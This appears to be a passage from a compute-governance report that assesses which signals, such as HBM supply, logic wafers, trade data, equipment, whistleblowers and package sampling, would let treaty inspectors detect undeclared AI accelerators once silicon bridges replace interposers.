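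The claim describes the 2026 commercial market fairly well, since Intel is only starting on EMIB-T and its reported trial yield is below TSMC's. It looks less secure from 2027 on, when several other companies plan to start, and it leaves out older EMIB.

But even if the claim is entirely true, it does not support counting interposers, because TSMC could keep its whole share of the market by selling CoWoS-L while the number of silicon interposer wafers fell towards zero. The concentration that Koopmanschap and Barten describe is a reason to put inspectors in TSMC's packaging plants.

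A violator also does not need "comparable scale or yield". A government that wanted 100,000 accelerators could use a small plant and discard half its output if it had enough spare dies and memory. For a treaty, it matters more whether anyone could build a poor alternative in secret, and the commercial market offers little evidence about that.

Their argument about secret fabs has a similar limit. They consider covert production of frontier AI chips infeasible today because the fabs are too large and complex to hide. That is persuasive for advanced logic, but a bridge programme could use a small part of a fab that has operated openly for twenty years.

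### A missed bridge is not a missed accelerator

A defender of production monitoring could accept everything above and still not worry about bridges, which cannot compute or store data. To build 100,000 accelerators with two logic dies each, a state would also need 200,000 working logic dies and about 800,000 HBM stacks, plus replacements for parts ruined in assembly. Scher and colleagues estimate that only two or three plants support the TSMC process behind most AI chips, and HBM also comes from very few suppliers. If inspectors reliably account for the logic dies and HBM, the state will have nothing to connect with its bridges.

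This reply is mostly right, and it explains why the published proposals lose little when bridges replace interposers. The proposals begin with logic and memory, which are scarce, whereas an interposer was only a convenient proxy for the finished accelerator.

Inspectors lose a second chance to find accelerators after another count has failed. The Sophgo case shows that such a count can fail. TSMC knew how many wafers it had made but was wrong about who would use them, and the dies reached Huawei. Whoever packaged those dies still needed memory and a way to connect it, so an independent count at a later stage might have revealed undeclared accelerators.

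To estimate roughly how much an extra count adds, suppose that inspectors count logic dies, HBM and interposers, and that each count independently has a 20 percent chance of missing a secret programme. The chance that all three miss it is 0.8 percent. If the programme switches to bridges and the interposer count becomes useless, the chance rises to 4 percent, which is five times as high but still low.

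Assuming that the two remaining counts would fail independently is generous, because a state that can divert logic dies might well be able to divert HBM, and the same corrupt officials could falsify both accounts. Losing the interposer count would also matter more in a country with its own logic and memory production. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging domestic supply chain that already makes some notable AI chips. If inspectors had poor access to that supply chain, both remaining counts could fail together. Inspectors would then most need the interposer count in the place where a government could most easily replace interposers with bridges.

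## What else would reveal undeclared bridge packages?

Memory and logic dies are the best remaining evidence of an undeclared accelerator, because the accelerator needs the same dies whether a bridge or an interposer connects them. Boards with bridges already inside would help inspectors find EMIB packages in particular. Most of the machines, films and masks would not reveal a programme making 100,000 accelerators a year, because they are too common or the programme would need too few of them. If a state made its own memory and logic dies, inspectors would depend mainly on people who knew about the programme and on finished accelerators they could open.

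### Memory stacks and logic wafers

Of the three HBM makers, SK hynix has 57 percent of the market, Samsung 22 percent and Micron 21 percent, according to *Prices surge amid supply shortages*, from Singapore's Economic Development Board. These companies know who buys each shipment, and customs offices record its value and destination if it crosses a border. HBM is also fairly specific to accelerators. Some network chips and supercomputer processors use it, but phones and ordinary PCs do not.

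A programme making 100,000 accelerators a year, with eight memory stacks each, would need nearly 900,000 stacks at an assembly yield of 90 percent. Each stack is about 11 millimetres square, is less than a millimetre thick and weighs about 0.2 grams, so a year's supply would weigh about 200 kilograms. A state could buy the stacks before an agreement began and store them in one room. To find such a stockpile, inspectors would have to compare the memory makers' past sales with the accelerators known to exist.

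A memory maker that wanted to help the programme could also report good stacks as scrap. Nvidia planned to make more than a million Blackwell chips a quarter, which at eight stacks each would require over 32 million stacks a year. The secret programme would need less than 3 percent as many. An HBM count is therefore much more reliable where the memory maker and its government support it.

TSMC, Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC make almost all the logic advanced enough for a competitive accelerator. One wafer holds about 65 logic dies of 800 square millimetres, so 100,000 accelerators with two such dies each would need at least 260 wafers a month. The real number would be higher, because large dies often have defects. The same programme would need only 82 wafers of long bridges, which far more fabs could make.

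The bumps on a logic wafer can also reveal its package type, because a die for a silicon interposer usually has fine bumps throughout, while one for EMIB has a mix of fine and coarse bumps. An inspector at the plant that adds the bumps could recognise this mix and ask who was supplying the bridges. But a state could store finished wafers for years, or order them under another customer's name, as Sophgo did.

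### The HBM shipments to Malaysia

Analysts have used trade data to work out whether Intel was packaging accelerators in Malaysia. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May '26 Edition* (2026), a collection of monthly chip-industry statistics, noted that Korean memory exports to Malaysia were rising. It plotted them with exports to the United States as a "proxy for Intel products and EMIB packaging".

The evidence seemed stronger by August. TrendForce reported that about $1.3 billion of HBM had gone to Malaysia, while shipments to Taiwan, where companies package most accelerators, had fallen below $3 billion. DIGITIMES credited SemiAnalysis with finding the shift from Taiwan to Malaysia. Analysts believed that only Intel could package HBM at scale in Malaysia, so they inferred that its plants were packaging it.

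Local evidence gives this some support. TechNode Global cites Hong Leong Investment Bank's view that Malaysian packaging contractors largely missed the boom in graphics processors and HBM in 2024 and 2025. If so, they are unlikely to have bought so much HBM a few months later.

The size of the shipments is harder to explain. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 contains $2,900 of HBM, so $1.3 billion would buy enough for about 450,000 B200s. Memory prices rose steeply in 2026, but even at twice the price, $1.3 billion would buy enough for more than 220,000. TrendForce does not say what period the $1.3 billion covers, but it may be a single month, since SemiAnalysis publishes monthly data.

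For comparison, *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (James, 2026) reports on an order for Google's AI processors in 2028 that would average about 250,000 a month. Intel did not say it was making its first batches of EMIB-T until December 2026. If the $1.3 billion was one month's trade, most of the HBM was probably not going straight into EMIB-T packages. Intel may have been building up stock for 2027 or using another packaging method.

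Intel also has its own accelerators. According to TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Taps SK hynix's Next-Gen HBM to Power Jaguar Shores* (2025), Intel's Gaudi 3 has eight HBM stacks, and SK hynix was working with Intel on memory for the Gaudi line. Some of the shipments could have been for these products or for testing.

Some of the exports may not have been HBM. Li (2026), an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, tracks Korean exports of "certain memory products" because they closely follow Samsung's and SK hynix's HBM revenue. This is sensible for forecasting revenue, but the correlation might not hold for one country in one month. Malaysia also receives a lot of ordinary memory. Asia Business Daily's *Malaysia Ranks First in Korean Semiconductor Export Growth* describes companies moving packaging and testing there from China because of American export restrictions.

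An inspector would want to know the number of memory stacks exported, but price changes make that harder to estimate from dollar figures. SemiAnalysis reports that the value of Korea's memory exports in April was 262 percent higher than a year earlier, while the combined weight of memory exports from Korea, China and Taiwan had hardly changed. A large rise in export value can therefore mean a small rise in the number of chips.

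Yield problems in TSMC's HBM packaging are another possible cause of the fall in shipments to Taiwan. *TSMC's HBM-Packaging Yield Issues Help Intel, Analysts Say*, an article reposted by Design & Reuse, blames such problems, although TSMC reports yields above 98 percent. If the problems did occur, TSMC might have ordered less HBM for a while even if no work moved to Malaysia.

A shipment's destination also doesn't identify the final customer. Im (2026) reports in *Korea's chip exposure to US tech giants deepens* that the Bank of Korea found that Korea's chip exports seem to be spreading across more countries while Korea depends increasingly on American technology companies. HBM sent to Penang might end up in a Google processor in an American data centre.

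Intel was probably receiving HBM in Malaysia for packaging. The trade data could not establish that the packages contained bridges, but it would have given an inspector good reason to visit Penang.

Comparing two countries' trade records can reveal more than either set alone. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Inspectors could compare Korean and Malaysian records of HBM in the same way.

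Tracking finished accelerators out of Malaysia would be harder. According to the trade ministry's *Trade Performance July 2026* (MITI, 2026), monthly exports of electrical and electronic products were 32 billion ringgit (roughly $8 billion) higher than a year earlier. That increase alone is several times the value of the HBM.

None of this would work if the memory never crossed a border. In 2024 Micron was considering making HBM in Malaysia, where it already had assembly and test plants, according to TrendForce's *Micron's HBM Expansion at Full Throttle* (2024). Stacks from a Malaysian plant could have reached Intel by lorry without appearing in Korean export data.

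A state with its own memory industry could do this on purpose. SemiAnalysis tracks CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, through exports from the areas around its plants. In April the value of those exports was 776 percent higher than a year earlier, though the number of chips had risen only 39 percent. The tracker leaves out everything CXMT sells inside China. If CXMT supplied HBM to a Chinese packaging plant, inspectors would need access to one of the two factories to find out.

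### Boards and build-up film

A bridge-based accelerator still needs a large organic board. At least seven companies could supply one, including Intel's four partners for EMIB boards, but fewer have experience embedding bridges. *Next Generation Advanced Substrate Technologies for Heterogeneous Integration* (van Eisden, Khurana et al.) explains that embedding the bridges adds steps to the panel line, which an inspector on the factory floor could see.

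Public statistics on boards are too general to reveal a secret programme. SemiAnalysis tracks the monthly revenue of Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus, which was 34 percent higher in April than a year earlier. It finds that most boards made in Taiwan go into PCs, while large boards for data centres account for most of the growth in value. Inspectors would therefore need the maker's own records of board sizes and customers.

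Inspectors would have to match each board to a declared product, as with loose bridges, though the contact pattern of an HBM stack would rule out most server processors. A state with its own board maker could avoid foreign suppliers, but that maker would have to learn to embed bridges or make CoWoS-L interposers instead. The state could also stockpile finished boards, but it would have to settle the accelerator's design first.

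Sales of the resin film between the board's copper layers would not by themselves reveal a secret programme. Most of the film comes from one company, Ajinomoto of Japan, but almost every PC processor sits on a board made with it. Suppose each accelerator has a board 80 millimetres square with 18 layers of film. If half the boards fail and 10 percent of the finished packages are also lost, 100,000 good accelerators take about 26,000 square metres of film. By comparison, 250 million PC processors, each on a board 40 millimetres square with eight layers, take 3.2 million square metres, so the secret programme would use less than 1 percent as much film as the PCs.

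### Machines, testers and masks

The thermocompression bonders that attach the dies come from a handful of specialist makers, including Hanmi and Hanwha in Korea, ASMPT in Singapore and Besi in the Netherlands. Perhaps ten companies in all make machines that place dies to within a few micrometres. They all know where they deliver their machines, and they often send engineers to maintain them.

Equipment orders reveal large expansions. In May 2026 TrendForce relayed reports that Intel had begun placing full-scale orders for EMIB equipment, which industry observers took as a sign that it had won major customers. In November Microsoft announced that it would use EMIB in its own chips.

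A secret programme could manage with far fewer machines. Suppose each accelerator has ten dies and each die takes a minute to bond. Making 100,000 accelerators would then require a million bonds, or about 16,700 machine-hours, which two machines running day and night could complete in a year. A state could take those machines from an HBM plant or buy them second-hand.

Import statistics do not help much because the categories are too broad. SemiAnalysis found that China's imports of wire bonders, which connect dies with thin loops of wire, were up 93 percent through April, but those machines are for ordinary packaging and are not used to join dies to a bridge. Imports of inspection equipment from Singapore were up 84 percent, but factories use such equipment for many kinds of chip.

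Two companies, Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States, sell most of the testers for advanced chips. If the final test takes half an hour, six machines can test 100,000 accelerators in a year. Again, six machines are too few to stand out, and the same machines can also test other large processors. Inspectors would learn more from the tester's log, which normally lists every package and whether it passed. The tester's operator could erase entries, so inspectors would need a protected copy.

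Mask orders are a weak signal for bridges. Three large independent companies, Photronics, Tekscend and Dai Nippon Printing, sell masks, and many chipmakers make their own. A plain bridge needs only about ten masks, and one set lasts for many thousands of wafers, so the programme might place a single order. It could also avoid masks by using direct-write machines, which draw a pattern on the wafer from a computer file. Some of those sold for packaging can draw EMIB's 2-micrometre lines. They are slow, but a plant processing 82 wafers a month would average fewer than three a day.

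Design files are also of limited use for finding bridges. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate the market for chip-design tools, but a bridge is simple enough to design with older or pirated software. The logic die is a better target for monitoring because it needs dozens of masks from an advanced mask shop, and its design files must include the pattern for its HBM connections.

### People who would know

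Packaging and test workers would have a much better idea of what they were making than a mature fab's staff would, because they handle HBM stacks and reticle-sized processors. They could also tell inspectors how many packages leave the plant.

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and say they could verify claims about chip production, among others. These methods would be especially useful against a state that made its own HBM, because their value does not depend on where the HBM came from. But such a state could threaten witnesses or choose staff for their loyalty. Inspectors would need to interview workers in private, and treaty members would have to offer protection to those who reported a violation.

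Nuclear inspections show the risk of relying on declared factories alone. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the older international system focused on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq, for example, came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments then gave inspectors wider powers, and the stronger system has had no known major failure, although it has faced few known attempts to cheat.

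Inspectors now also receive tips from national intelligence agencies and can investigate suspected sites. For accelerators, a tip about a packaging line might come from intercepted purchase orders or a worker, and inspectors would then need to visit promptly.

### Opening packages in data centres

Inspectors could also choose some finished accelerators at random and check that each came from a declared production line. They could do this during the visits to declared data centres that Scher and Thiergart propose for counting chips and installing cameras.

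Inspectors could first read the chips' identification numbers electronically and compare them with the manufacturers' records. A processor usually has such a number, and JEDEC's HBM2 standard, for example, provides for a register in each memory stack that holds its maker's identity and a serial number. If a stack that Samsung had sold to one company turned up in another company's accelerator, inspectors would have found a diversion. An operator might falsify the numbers with altered software, so inspectors should read some accelerators on their own equipment.

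Inspectors could X-ray accelerators to see the number and layout of the bridges without destroying anything. If the layout differed from the declared design, they could open the package, examine the dies under a microscope and cut through a bridge to measure its layers. TechInsights found the TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend through this kind of teardown.

The sampling formula that works for wafers also works for accelerators. For a 90 percent chance of picking at least one undeclared package, inspectors would need to examine:

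| Undeclared share of the accelerators in a data centre | Number to examine | Cost if inspectors destroyed them all, at $35,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | About $0.8 million |
| 1% | About 230 | About $8 million |
| 0.1% | About 2,300 | About $81 million |

Inspectors would need to destroy only a few packages, because the electronic check and X-rays would clear most of them. The table is based on the assumption that inspectors recognise an undeclared package when they see one. An exact copy with genuine parts would pass an X-ray, so the serial numbers matter more.

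The bigger limitation is that inspectors can only sample accelerators they have access to, and a state could put all its undeclared ones in a secret data centre. Sampling would still discourage companies from mixing undeclared accelerators into declared halls, where power and cooling are already available. Inspectors could also examine accelerators that customs officers seize or that turn up on the second-hand market.

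### Could bridge dies carry identifying marks?

A fab could easily print its name and a design number in the bridge's copper. This would identify the fab and the product but not the individual bridge, because a mask prints the same pattern in every exposure. A number written on the edge of the wafer would not identify individual bridges either, because cutting the wafer separates the dies from the edge.

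Giving each bridge its own number would take an extra step. A passive bridge has no transistors to store a number, but the fab could include a row of small copper links and cut some of them with a laser. Each link is either cut or whole, so n links can represent 2ⁿ numbers. A million accelerators with twelve bridges each would need 12 million numbers, and 24 links provide 16.8 million. At one bridge a second, a single machine could mark them all in about 139 days.

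The fab should mark the front of each bridge die, because thinning would grind a mark off the back. The resin and the upper dies would later cover the front mark, so inspectors would have to open the package to read it reliably.

Marks on bridges would help inspectors find those diverted from lawful production, but would not stop a secret fab, which could omit the marks or copy them from lawful bridges. If a company falsely claimed that half of its substrates had failed, inspectors could ask to see the missing bridges by number. They could trace a registered bridge found in an undeclared accelerator to the fab that made it, and two bridges with the same number would prove that someone had copied a mark.

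### Which signals survive the move to bridges?

The table ranks the signals by how useful they remain once bridges replace interposers. A signal ranks lower if other products also cause it or if a small programme would barely affect it.

| Rank | Signal | Main suppliers | Effect of the move to bridges | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HBM supply | 3 | None | Stockpiles and domestic HBM |
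| 2 | Advanced logic wafers | 4 | None | False customers and domestic fabs |
| 3 | Sampling finished packages | Not applicable | None, and X-rays can show the bridges | Secret data centres |
| 4 | Packaging staff and intelligence | Not applicable | Little | Threats against witnesses |
| 5 | Large boards | At least 7 | More informative for EMIB, unchanged for CoWoS-L | Similar boards for servers |
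| 6 | Bonding and placement machines | About 10 | Little | A small programme needs very few |
| 7 | Test equipment | 2 | None | Shared with other processors |
| 8 | Build-up film | 1 | None | PCs use far more |
| 9 | Bridge masks and design files | 3 for masks, 3 for software | Much weaker than for large interposers | One small order, or none |

HBM ranks slightly above logic because it is more specific to accelerators and its three main makers sell it as a separate product. In a country that made both, staff, intelligence and finished packages would rank above both until inspectors gained access to the memory and logic plants.

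These signals are most useful when compared with each other. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that nuclear inspectors check a state's declarations against their own measurements and against outside information such as news and trade data. If a memory maker declared 8 million stacks sold to a company that had declared only 500,000 eight-stack accelerators, inspectors could ask where the other 4 million stacks were.

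### Objections on cost and secrecy

Memory makers would object that their sales records reveal customers' plans and give rivals an advantage in negotiations. They could leave out prices and report only quantities, serial numbers and buyers. Krawec suggests that data-centre owners privately submit hardware inventories, including HBM, to a verification body, as states do with nuclear declarations. But Krawec rates this as hard to achieve at present because no international body has the power to demand such reports.

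Logic fabs have more sensitive secrets, because their processes are worth billions of dollars. Inspectors could count wafers as they enter and leave without seeing how the fab processes them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. These precedents make access to a site seem achievable, but they are less relevant to protecting commercial secrets. Fabs would want strict limits on what inspectors could photograph or take away.

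Data-centre operators might fear that an accelerator removed for examination would contain private data or a valuable AI model. HBM loses its contents when the power is off, so inspectors could remove accelerators after a shutdown and leave any permanent storage behind. Keeping the accelerator's design secret is harder. Anyone can buy an Nvidia accelerator and open it, but Google does not normally sell its processors to competitors. Inspectors could examine processors like Google's in a jointly supervised laboratory and report only whether the package matched its declaration.

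The same nuclear study estimates that inspecting AI chips in data centres would cost at most about as much as the nuclear inspections that states already accept. That estimate does not include factories. Monitoring the main HBM and advanced logic plants should add fairly few sites, far fewer than monitoring every board maker and mature fab would.

Board makers also worry about secrecy, since a board's layout can reveal a product a year or more before it goes on sale. An inspector could count the boards, measure them and use an X-ray system that outputs only the number of bridges. The inspector would need the full layout only if those numbers did not match a declared product.
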